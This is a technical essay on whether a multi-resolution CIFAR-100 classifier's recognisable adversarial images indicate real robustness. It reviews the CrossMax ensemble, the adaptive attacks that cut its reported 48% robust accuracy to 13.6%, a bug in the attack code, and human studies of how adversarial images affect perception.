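Gradients can be aligned without attacked images. Ganz and colleagues aligned them to class means on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using only the labelled datasets. They also report that their approach worked better than adversarial training for vision transformers trained from scratch. Their version that takes its directions from a diffusion model is less useful here, because the classifier then also learns from that model and from the images used to train it.

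Joint energy-based models learn to model images as well as classify them, which explains more directly why their gradients would produce recognisable pictures. During training, the network generates images by starting from noise and repeatedly following its own input gradient, adding a little noise at each step. Training then raises the probability the network assigns to real photographs and lowers the probability it assigns to the generated images. If the gradient leads to static, the network learns to assign static a lower probability. After training, following the gradient of a class's logit should therefore produce something like a photograph of that class.

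This procedure needs only the classifier's own training images, though developers can add others. A classifier trained this way can learn to generate images from CIFAR alone, but only because generating them is part of its training. The multi-resolution network never has to generate an image during training, so a successful energy-based model would not show that multi-resolution input could also produce this ability.

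The closest evidence for CIFAR-100 comes from Wang and colleagues' network, which had no ImageNet pretraining. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparison, attacks on it produced only suggestive patterns. Wang and colleagues used millions of generated images, but the diffusion model that produced them was trained only on CIFAR.

CIFAR-100 is also a harder test than CIFAR-10 because it has a tenth as many training images per class and many of its classes look alike. A network may need more detail to tell a maple from an oak than to tell a truck from a horse. The CIFAR-10 results make it likely that some recognisable features would still appear without pretraining, but they are weaker evidence that all 100 classes would be as clear as those in the published gallery.

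### What ImageNet could add

Pretraining on ImageNet may contribute to the effect partly by teaching the network what some target classes look like before it sees a CIFAR-100 image. ImageNet has classes for Granny Smith apples, the Arabian camel and alps, and many for snakes. The pear-to-apple and camel-to-rabbit examples both involve at least one class that ImageNet also covers.

Other CIFAR-100 classes, such as clouds, maple trees and girls, have no close counterpart among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the shapes came from class knowledge learned on ImageNet, pictures of apples and camels should be easier to recognise than pictures of clouds and maples. Anyone could check this without training a network by comparing how often people recognise each group in the 400 published pictures, using real CIFAR-100 photographs as a baseline.

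Pretraining can still expose the network to objects that ImageNet does not label, since many of the photographs contain people, trees and clouds in the background. Pretraining could also help by teaching the network general features, such as contours, fur and shading, that it can combine into new objects. It learns these features from photographs that are larger and far more varied than CIFAR's.

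The noise from the brittle ResNet152 rules out pretraining as a sufficient cause, but it could still be a necessary one.

### An experiment that would decide it

The most informative test would be to train CIFAR-100 classifiers both from pretrained weights and from scratch, each with and without the multi-resolution input. Fort and Lakshminarayanan have published pictures for only two of these four combinations.

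| Starting weights | Single-resolution input | Multi-resolution input |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Noise | Recognisable pictures |
| Random | No pictures published | No pictures published |

The two existing networks may differ in more than resolution. A better single-resolution control would receive four copies of the image at the full 32 × 32 pixels, each with its own random noise and shifts. It would then have the same 12 input channels and random changes as the multi-resolution network, and would lack only the lower-resolution copies.

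All four networks should also have the same design. A ResNet18 is a practical choice because Fort and Lakshminarayanan have already trained one from scratch and finetuned one from ImageNet weights. They used batch normalisation only for finetuning, so the experiment would need the same setting throughout. Mixup should also be the same across the networks, ideally with a second set of runs without it.

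The networks' accuracy on unmodified images should match too, because attacks on a network that confuses maples with oaks can hardly produce distinct pictures of each. The pretrained networks would probably be more accurate. Stopping their training earlier is the simplest way to correct for this, but it might also change the pictures, because resistance to attacks peaked early in finetuning and then declined. It would be safer to save each network at several points during training and compare the pictures at every level of accuracy that all four reach.

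The attack would then generate four pictures of every class for each network, starting from a grey square, with the same number of steps and equal effort to tune the step size. People who do not know the target class would choose which of the 100 classes each picture shows, with real photographs mixed in. If they recognised about half of the 400 pictures from each network, the sampling error of the difference between two networks would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of ten points would be hard to attribute to chance. Several training runs per combination would show how much the result varies between runs.

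If R is the share of pictures that people recognise, the effect of the coarse copies without pretraining is

R(random weights, multi-resolution) − R(random weights, single-resolution)

A large difference without pretraining would show that the multi-resolution input can produce the effect when the network is trained on CIFAR-100 alone. If the difference were near zero without pretraining but large with it, this method would need ImageNet pretraining to produce the effect. Pretraining another network on ImageNet without the classes that overlap with CIFAR-100 could then show whether pretraining helps by teaching the network those classes or by teaching it general features.

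Generating pictures with the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 would be a first step that takes much less compute. Given the trained network, it requires only 400 gradient steps for each of ten classes. Clear pictures would show that the multi-resolution recipe can work without ImageNet pretraining on the easier dataset. If the pictures were only noise, there would be less reason to expect better from a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class.

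## Measured robustness of the classifier that draws the pictures

Fort and Lakshminarayanan regard the pictures as a sign of robustness, and their measurements seemed to support this. Their best CIFAR-100 system without adversarial training reached an adversarial accuracy of about 48% at the usual bound of 8/255, five percentage points above the leading classifier on RobustBench. Attacks designed for this defence later reduced a similar classifier's adversarial accuracy to 13.6%. Much of the difference comes from how the defence combines the predictions of its layers.

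### Attacks that fool only the last layers

The self-ensemble is based on an experiment with a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear probe for CIFAR-10 on every layer. Each probe is a single set of weights that turns that layer's activations into class scores. They then attacked 128 images with perturbations of up to 8/255, so that the network's final output was a wrong class chosen in advance.

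The attack fooled the probes on the last few layers but hardly lowered the accuracy of the earlier probes. The target class's probability rose only at the very end of the network. When the final layer labelled a dog "car", the probes on most earlier layers still scored "dog" higher than "car".

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked individual layers, using 512 images. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer but fell much less at distant layers. The layers formed three rough groups (early, middle and late), and attacks on one group generally did not carry over to the others. They call this adversarial layer de-correlation. It suggests a defence in which every layer makes a prediction and the attacker has to fool many of them at once.

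Each of these attacks targeted a single layer, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to fool many layers at once. No layer was robust by itself, since a direct attack reduced each one's accuracy to zero. The defence works only if a single small change can't fool most layers at once, even though separate changes can fool each of them.

### Combining the layers with CrossMax

CrossMax combines predictions in four steps that limit the influence of any single layer. The simplest alternative, averaging the logits, lets one layer with an extreme logit determine the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea for CrossMax from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

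1. In each layer, subtract the highest logit from all the logits, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0 and the rest score below 0.
2. For each class, subtract its highest score in any layer from its scores in all layers.
3. For each class, take the median score across the layers. The self-ensemble takes the third-highest score instead, because early layers are less accurate than late ones.
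4. Report the class with the highest result.

The invented example below has three layers and three classes. The photograph shows a pear, and an attack has pushed the last layer strongly towards "apple". Each cell gives the scores for pear, apple and snake, in that order.

| | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4, 1, 0 | 0, −3, −4 | 0, −3, 0 |
| Middle layer | 5, 2, −1 | 0, −3, −6 | 0, −3, −2 |
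| Last layer | 2, 12, 0 | −10, 0, −12 | −10, 0, −8 |
| Combined by mean | 3.7, 5.0, −0.3 | | |
| Combined by CrossMax | | | 0, −3, −2 |

The mean gives "apple" because of the single logit of 12. CrossMax gives "pear", which two of the three layers rank first. The second step compares each class only with its own best layer, so "snake" ends up ahead of "apple" even though every layer ranks "snake" last.

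The order of the two subtractions strongly affects robust accuracy. For an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet18s under attacks of 4/255, robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in the order above and 0% with the order reversed. It was 4% with neither subtraction or with only the first, and 0% with only the second.

The example also shows how CrossMax can obstruct a gradient attack. The papers do not derive this, but it follows from the arithmetic. "Pear" scores exactly 0 because two layers rank it first. A small change to the image shifts the logits in those layers, but subtracting each layer's highest logit cancels the shift. The score stays at 0 until one of the two layers ranks another class first, so its gradient is zero and the attacker cannot use it to work out how to lower the score.

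With CrossMax, the attacker can still try to raise the "apple" score, but that score depends on only one layer at a time, and that layer can change from step to step. With a plain mean, every logit in every layer contributes to the gradient. CrossMax can therefore make an attack fail without making the layers more robust.

### Where the 48% comes from

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their classifiers with the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised defences. Its first attack uses the cross-entropy loss, and its second uses a loss based on the gaps between logits. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for classifiers trained without adversarial training.

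| Classifier | Test images | Untouched images | Adversarial accuracy | After the first attack | After both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 21.88% | 13.28% |
| Its last three epochs, combined | 128 | 66.63% | 47.66% | 39.06% | 37.50% |
| Self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 34.77% | 30.08% |
| Three self-ensembles, combined | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 40.63% | 37.32% |

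The last two columns show the share of images the classifier still labelled correctly after each attack. Adversarial accuracy is measured by showing the finished images to the classifier again. It is higher because the noise and shifts are new each time.

The three combined self-ensembles have a headline adversarial accuracy of 48.16%. After both attacks, the same system's accuracy is 37.32%, below the 42.67% of the network by Wang and colleagues that it was supposed to surpass. Light adversarial training raises the two figures to 51.28% and 43.04%, so the reported nine-point lead over that network shrinks to less than half a point when accuracy is measured after both attacks.

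The stricter measure may understate robustness, because a randomised classifier can mislabel an image by chance during a long attack. But the higher figure overstates robustness when the attacker has prepared for only a few draws of the noise. A better test would optimise each image against many draws and then average the accuracy over new ones.

Using CrossMax to combine snapshots of one network from its last three training epochs raised adversarial accuracy from 25.00% to 47.66%. This should also have raised suspicion, because such similar snapshots probably share most of their weaknesses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan themselves found the gain somewhat surprising. It is easier to explain if CrossMax mainly hindered the attack.

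The paper compares its figures with those on the RobustBench leaderboard, but the classifier could not have been listed there. RobustBench accepts only defences that always give the same output for the same image, partly because randomness makes attacks hard to evaluate.

### Signs of gradient masking

Very confident predictions can mask a classifier's gradients, as in the rounding problem that Croce and Hein described. Random inputs can also mask them, because the gradient at one step may no longer apply at the next.

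*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* looked for masking by plotting the loss around an image. Zhang and colleagues chose one direction towards a known adversarial image and another at random, at right angles to it, and measured the loss at many combinations of the two:

L(x + αd₁ + βd₂)

With the defence running normally, the loss surface had large spikes and many local minima where an attack could get stuck. Using the same random draw every time made the surface much smoother but left one significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over several draws made the surface smooth on a large scale, with small spikes remaining. Randomness was therefore the main cause of the spikes, though the remaining minimum suggests it was not the only obstacle to attacks.

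These plots cover only a small slice of a space with 3,072 dimensions. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues devised a second check, which tests the attack directly. It replaces the classifier's final layer with one trained so that every image has an adversarial image nearby. Any attack strong enough for a trustworthy evaluation should then succeed. The original evaluation code succeeded in only 60% of cases, so it missed adversarial images known to exist in the other 40%. The attack was therefore too weak to establish the reported figures, though this check doesn't measure how robust the real classifier is.

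Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought gradient masking was very unlikely. They tested different versions of CrossMax on a self-ensemble that had also received light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06% when they kept both subtractions but replaced the final selection with a mean. They argued that it would have fallen much further if masking had been responsible for the robustness. However, they attacked each version separately and didn't check whether images that fooled the mean version also fooled CrossMax. Adversarial training had probably also given the network some real robustness, which it would keep with a mean.

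The recognisable pictures may have made the robustness figures seem more credible, since an attack must follow a useful gradient to draw an apple from a grey square. But that attack takes 400 steps and can change the image by a large amount, so the randomness partly averages out and the broad slope of the loss matters most. An attack limited to 8/255 has to cope with small spikes in the loss. The pictures also seem to come from the network without CrossMax, so they can't show whether CrossMax masks gradients.

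### An attack built for this defence

Zhang and colleagues built their adaptive attack from standard techniques and used it on networks they had trained with the official code, without adversarial training. They tested 100 images from each dataset and repeated every measurement ten times because the classifier's outputs vary.

The attack restores a usable gradient by replacing CrossMax with a plain mean, leaving all the layers and their predictions unchanged. It optimises images against this version and then gives them to the original classifier. If CrossMax had made the layers robust, these images should have failed.

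To deal with the noise and shifts, they averaged the gradient over several random draws r₁ to rₙ:

ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(x, rᵢ)

The technique is called expectation over transformation. It produces a change to the image that works for most draws rather than one.

Some images fooled the version of the classifier that used the mean but not the one that used CrossMax. For these, the attack took a few more steps against the full defence. Such steps had worked poorly when they started from the original photograph, but these images were close enough to an adversarial one for the masked gradient to be useful. The attack restarted this last stage several times for images that still did not fool the full defence.

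The table shows accuracy as Zhang and colleagues added each technique. The last row gives the final figures from their corrected version, and the rows above it come from the first version.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack on the plain-mean version | 32.6% | 22.2% |
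| Gradients averaged over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps on the full defence | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeated restarts (first version) | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Final result (corrected version) | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain projected gradient descent lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, probably because its 500 steps gave the randomness more time to average out. Switching to the mean then removed at least another third of the remaining accuracy. With only 100 images, the sampling error of the corrected figures is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a fall from 47.9% to 13.6%.

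Jordan's test of ten models shows the effect of CrossMax more directly. The CrossMax ensemble had about 78% accuracy on images made by attacking it. An ordinary ensemble of the same models also had 78% accuracy on those images, although attacking it directly reduced its accuracy to 2.4%. The attack through CrossMax therefore failed to find images that fool even a brittle ensemble. Images made by attacking the ordinary ensemble reduced the CrossMax ensemble's accuracy to 2.2%, so CrossMax added no robustness in this test.

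### The error in the first version

When *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* appeared in November 2024, its abstract gave the defence's robust accuracy as 1% on CIFAR-100 and 4% on CIFAR-10. Fort tried to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of each change to an image, and got different results. Fort then examined the original code and found that it allowed changes far larger than 8/255.

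The mistake was in the repeated rounds. Within each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255 from the round's starting image. But the next round started from the image that the previous one had already altered, and treated it as the original. It could then add up to another 8/255, so that after n rounds the limit had become

8n/255

Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255, more than 60% of the full brightness range and plainly visible. One attacked image in Fort's note had changed by 83/255.

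Jie Zhang confirmed the problem by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly acknowledged it two days later. Fort documented it in the note of 22 January 2025. The corrected version by Zhang and colleagues raised the figures to 13.6% on CIFAR-100 and 10.9% on CIFAR-10.

The bug invalidated the claim that the classifier had almost no robustness, but not the claim that the original evaluation was too weak. Fort describes the bug as affecting only attacks that ran for more than one round. The first three techniques in the table don't appear to need more than one round, and they had already reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy to 19.5%. The restarts, which used many rounds, reduced accuracy from 12.5% to 0.3%, and the bug probably mattered most there.

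### Fort's figure for a larger self-ensemble

Fort also ran adaptive attacks that stayed within 8/255 and reported a preliminary adversarial accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort tested the 54-layer self-ensemble, not the public demonstration version, so this result doesn't directly contradict the 13.6%.

The 54-layer version may be much stronger, as Fort argues, but the AutoAttack results don't show it. The network Zhang and colleagues trained scored 47.9%, and the self-ensemble in the original paper scored 46.29%. If the demonstration network is much weaker, AutoAttack missed the difference, which is another reason to distrust the original figures.

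The attacks also differed. Fort's note does not describe its attack in enough detail to compare its strength with that of Zhang and colleagues' attack, and it omits the number of test images and the exact result. The higher figure could reflect a more robust classifier, a weaker attack or both. Running the same attack on both classifiers would settle this, but neither Fort nor Zhang and colleagues have published such a test.

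The two sides disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Fort concludes that the defence keeps some robustness, not that the headline figure of 48% was correct. If the true figure for the larger version is a little above 20%, it is still less than half of that.

### The best CIFAR-100 figures in 2026

Neither figure is competitive with the results of adversarial training. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods for small networks of the ResNet-18 type and lists robust accuracies of about 26% to 28% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The lowest of the 38 entries on the RobustBench leaderboard has 18.95%, which is also above 13.6%. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where the multi-resolution defence has 10.9% and the top RobustBench classifier has 73.71%.

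The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench is still the 2023 network by Wang and colleagues, which produced only suggestive patterns in the picture comparison. Its accuracy is 42.67% under AutoAttack and 0.01 points lower under the strongest known attack. Bunzel reports a highest AutoAttack result of 44.78%, for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the same network after training. An attack that replaces this operation with a smoother one when computing gradients reduces MeanSparse's accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below that of the original network.

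Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They adversarially trained a large vision transformer on a mixture of real and generated images. It correctly classified 82.45% of untouched CIFAR-100 images and 44.07% of images attacked with AutoAttack. The leaderboard does not include this result.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, gave the 2023 network a new final stage that compares an image's features with a prototype for each class. Robust accuracy rose from 42.7% to 43.1%. The evaluation used a quarter of the test images and a shortened attack, so the 0.4-point gain is not firm evidence of an improvement.

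The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 in 2026 is about 43% to 44%, hardly more than in 2023. All the classifiers at this level rely on adversarial training.

### Recognisable attacks without robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan write in their paper's introduction that a model with interpretable attacks "will also be adversarially robust". The multi-resolution classifier is a clear exception, so the hypothesis fails in this strictest form. Without the self-ensemble, the classifier scored only 25.00% even in the original tests.

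Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net as another exception. Its gradients are also interpretable, but it has little robustness. This 2019 defence deletes random pixels and fills the gaps by matrix estimation, which reconstructs a grid of numbers from its overall pattern. In *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented ME-Net and twelve other published defences, even though the original evaluations had tried to use adaptive attacks.

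Two exceptions are compatible with the weaker hypothesis that models with interpretable gradients tend to be more robust. Adversarially trained networks fit this tendency, as do most of the classifiers that Ganz and colleagues trained to have aligned gradients. But the robustness of any particular classifier still has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a trustworthy sign of robustness, but still consider the multi-resolution method useful for making and altering images.

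Fort objects that some successful attacks within 8/255 also change what people see, as two images shown to a lecture audience suggested, and that these attacks should perhaps not count as failures of the classifier. If such attacks were common, robust accuracy would understate how well the classifier matches human judgement. The 48% figure would still not hold, because the claim to have surpassed other classifiers used the standard measure, which counts every change of label within the bound as a failure.

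The multi-resolution classifier and ME-Net both alter their input at random, which may make them look more robust than they are. Random changes to the input can help a long attack produce a recognisable picture, as they did with CLIP, but they can also make a short attack fail by disturbing its gradient. A randomised defence could therefore produce clear pictures and score well under a standard attack even if its layers are easy to fool. Comparing pictures with AutoAttack scores would then make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, unless AutoAttack is run in a way that accounts for the randomness.

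## Whether people see the target class

Fort objects that some attacks within 8/255 also change what people see, which can only be tested with human viewers. No published experiment measures how often this happens with the multi-resolution classifier, or how often people recognise the pictures in its galleries. Vision scientists' controlled experiments on other networks show how large such effects can be and how easily an informal test can mislead.

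### The lecture audience at EPFL

In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, Fort showed the audience two attacked CIFAR-100 images. No pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. The self-ensemble labelled the picture of a house "road" and the picture of the sea "mountain". Fort gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from and reports that most people chose the same wrong labels as the classifier.

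This is interesting but weak evidence. Fort selected both images and does not report the number of viewers, their votes or the full list of choices. There was no control, such as a second audience labelling the unaltered images from the same list. At 32 by 32 pixels, some people might mistake even the original sea for a mountain. People in a lecture hall may also influence each other's answers. Fort writes that successful attacks "not infrequently" affect human perception, but gives no rate.

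Zhang and colleagues found recognisable features in only some of their attacks, such as the one that changed the classification from sea to apple. They judged this themselves, by looking at the changes magnified and displayed separately from the photographs. A magnified pattern can resemble an apple even if nobody would see one in the attacked photograph, where the sea is still visible.

How often people agree with a network's label depends partly on the answers they can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a network's label for images made to fool it, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. Much of it seemed to come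 from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, and such guesses work well when there are only a few possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of images, the answer options and other details of the design, agreement fell almost to chance. The EPFL audience could have guessed in the same way. Someone who sees a bluish shape and has to choose between "mountain" and a few unrelated classes may pick "mountain" without seeing a mountain.

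### Small changes and brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people in a laboratory. They added a layer to each of ten ImageNet networks to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze, then attacked all ten networks at once. The attacks changed pixel values by 32/255, four times the usual bound. Participants saw each image for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

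To check that the attacks did more than spoil the image, Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each change upside down before adding it to the photograph, which kept its strength but broke its connection with the objects in the picture. People made more mistakes with the real attacks than with the inverted ones. In another condition, neither answer was correct. An airplane might carry a change towards "dog", while the participant had to choose between cat and dog. People chose the target more often than chance, so the attack had pushed their answers towards it.

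With unlimited time, people could generally still identify the original object. The experiment therefore shows that attacks can influence a hurried guess, but not that people see the target class under normal viewing.

A later study by an overlapping team removed the time limit. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment with 389 participants, one version carried an attack towards the class in the question and the other an attack towards a different class. The original photograph showed neither class. With changes of only 2/255, people chose the version that matched the question 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that had not been used to make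 the attacks chose it 85.3% of the time.

The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change, but it remained small. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even with changes of 16/255. People can find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another and still see an omelette in both, so this result is weak evidence that small attacks change what people see.

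The paper's first experiment apparently reports the same data as the 2018 study, so it should not count as a replication. It has the same 38 participants, with the same numbers for each pair of classes.

### Stronger effects from robust networks

Attacks on adversarially trained networks have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained ones. They showed 119 people, recruited online, each image for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

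The largest changes in the main comparison had a Euclidean length of 30. With attacks on one of the robust networks, people failed to name the original animal in about 90% of answers. When the attack had a target, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Attacks of the same length on the ordinary network didn't make people more likely to choose the target, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal, so the size of the change alone can't explain the result. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

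These changes are larger than a standard attack. Each image has 150,528 pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, so a length of 30 spread evenly over them amounts to

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077, or about 20/255

per value. An attack that changes every value by exactly 8/255 has a length of only about 12. With the most effective network, people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time at a length of 9. Some effect within the usual bound is therefore plausible, which makes Fort's demonstration more credible, but the 60% figure does not apply to attacks of that size. The images were also much larger than CIFAR images.

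Gaziv and colleagues repeated the targeted attack starting from random noise, much as Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a grey square. People chose the target 70% of the time, but for some animals the images often looked unconvincing. With only nine options, a faint hint of wings may be enough to make "bird" the best answer, so a high score does not prove that people would name the object without a list to choose from.

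*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* describes a related experiment on CIFAR-10 by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020). They generated images that two networks confidently assigned to different classes. When one network was ordinary and the other had been made robust by adversarial training, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the image. So a robust network can match human judgement better than an ordinary one and still confidently label images that people cannot recognise.

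### Whole images that a network treats as equivalent

The galleries consist of complete images rather than small changes to photographs. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) is the closest controlled test. A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity as a natural image at a chosen layer of a network. Feather and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust random noise until the activities matched. About 20 people in each experiment then assigned each image to one of 16 classes.

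People easily recognised images matched at the early layers of ordinary networks because these closely resembled the originals. For images matched at the last layers, recognition fell almost to chance, although the networks still classified them as intended. Adversarial training made the late-layer images much more recognisable, while training with random changes of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, people recognised them less often than natural photographs.

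The experiment also provides human evidence on how much the optimiser contributes. Feather and colleagues added a penalty that favoured smooth images when generating metamers from an ordinary AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often than those made without the penalty, but less often than images from an adversarially trained AlexNet without the penalty. Feather and colleagues did not test the multi-resolution grids that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used, which might help more than the penalty did.

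More robust networks did not reliably give more recognisable images. Across 26 vision networks, robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.73, mostly because of the gap between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. These results fit the weak form of the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, but they make recognisability a poor way to rank networks that are already fairly robust.

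Feather and colleagues looked at examples informally before each experiment and found that this let them predict only the largest effects. The difference between the multi-resolution network's pictures of apples and the brittle network's static may be large enough to judge by eye. It is much harder to tell that way whether people can recognise most of the 400 gallery pictures or only a familiar minority.

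Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) found in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* that the advantage of robust networks depends on how researchers generate the images. They searched for images that kept a class unit active while changing the activity of an earlier layer as much as possible. Twenty-five people then chose each image's class from 12 options. Images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were more recognisable overall than those from an ordinary one. But as the search targeted changes in deeper layers, images from the robust network became less recognisable and those from the ordinary network became more so. The search used an image generator trained on natural pictures, which may have supplied some of the recognisable structure.

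### When an attack changes the right answer

Robust accuracy depends on the assumption that the attack has not changed the right answer. If people with plenty of time agree that the attacked image shows a mountain, that assumption is false, and the benchmark wrongly counts "mountain" as an error. The attack may still matter for security, since misleading both a person and a machine can cause harm, but it doesn't show that the classifier classifies the image differently from people.

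Researchers can check the assumption by asking people to label the attacked images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) did this for photographs covered by geometric patterns. Six people chose among ten classes and were right more than 93% of the time at every level of difficulty, so the patterns rarely hid the object.

For attacks within 8/255, the best estimate comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The team attacked a very robust CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, and the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

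On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one person did so with high confidence. They called the rest invalid and split them into deceptive images, where most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and ambiguous images, which had no clear object.

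| Result under attack | Test images |
|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 280 |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 440 |

The deceptive images are the kind that Fort showed at EPFL. They make up about 11% of the network's errors, so the effect is real but accounts for a small part of them. Leaving out all the invalid images raises robust accuracy from 73.71% to

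7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

This correction probably raises the network's accuracy too much. The team labelled only images that the network got wrong, so the calculation removes invalid images from the errors but keeps any that the network classified correctly. The network also misclassifies about 630 test images without an attack, and some of those photographs may have been unclear already. Three raters who all work on the project are too few for a precise estimate, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge.

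The share of invalid images also depends on the classifier. Faint noise can fool a brittle network while leaving the object visible to people, but an attack on a very robust network may have to alter the object itself. The share could therefore be lower for the multi-resolution classifier, although its recognisable gradients might raise it.

Even the CIFAR-10 rate of invalid errors would not support the original robustness claim. Zhang and colleagues measured 13.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the other 86.4% of images were errors. If 28% of those errors were invalid, as in the CIFAR-10 study, removing them would raise robust accuracy to only about 18%. This estimate is rough because the 28% comes from another dataset, but it is still far below the 48% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported.

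Invalid images can also affect adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that, after an attack during training, looks like a dog or a mixture of the two. The network then learns to call this image a horse, even though people may disagree. Checking only the final test images would miss this problem.

Some attacked images may not have a single correct label. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images near the boundaries between a network's classes to find ones that people interpret differently. For such images, the share of people who choose each label is more informative than the majority's answer.

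### Other AI models as raters

AI models can label thousands of images cheaply, but they can recognise fewer or more of them than people do. On the attacked CIFAR-10 images, GPT-4 gave the original label 44% of the time, compared with 64% for the three people. Relying on GPT-4 alone would have greatly overstated how often the attacks hid the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues warned GPT-4 about possible attacks in the prompt, but this improved the results by only about 5%. In the Gemma experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, however, GPT-5 identified images that people would not easily recognise.

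A group of models may predict human recognition better than a single model. Feather and colleagues tested many other networks on each network's metamers and found that, across 219 combinations of network and layer, their average recognition rate closely followed the human rate. A varied group of networks can therefore help predict which sets of images people will find easier to recognise, but this result doesn't show that the group can predict what people see in a particular image.

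*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared people's judgements of individual images with those of 17 robust ImageNet classifiers that had not been used to make the images. Sixty people judged 1,008 images, with ten judgements per image. A classifier agreed with a person 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen because other robust classifiers disagreed about them, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary photographs. More robust classifiers did not match people noticeably better.

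Other models could quickly pick out pictures in the CIFAR-100 gallery that are likely to be hard to recognise, but they could not replace a test with people.

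## What the pictures reveal about features and decision boundaries

Even if people recognised every picture in the gallery, it would still be unclear what the pictures reveal about the classifier. They might show that it relies on the same features as people do, such as the outline and colour of an apple. They might also show something about its decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where the predicted class changes. Explanations of why some gradients lead to pictures and others to static start from either features or decision boundaries.

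### The gradient of an ideal classifier

A perfect classifier would not necessarily draw good pictures. Suppose it knows exactly how probable each image x is among images of class y, written p(x|y), and among all images, written p(x). Its gradient then follows from Bayes' rule, as in the training targets that Ganz and colleagues took from a diffusion model:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

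A targeted attack follows ∇ log p(y|x), because the cross-entropy loss is −log p(y|x). By Bayes' rule, this gradient equals ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x). The first term points towards typical images of the class. Subtracting the second removes whatever that class has in common with the others, including most of what makes an image look like a photograph. This leaves only the evidence that separates the classes, which may be invisible to people.

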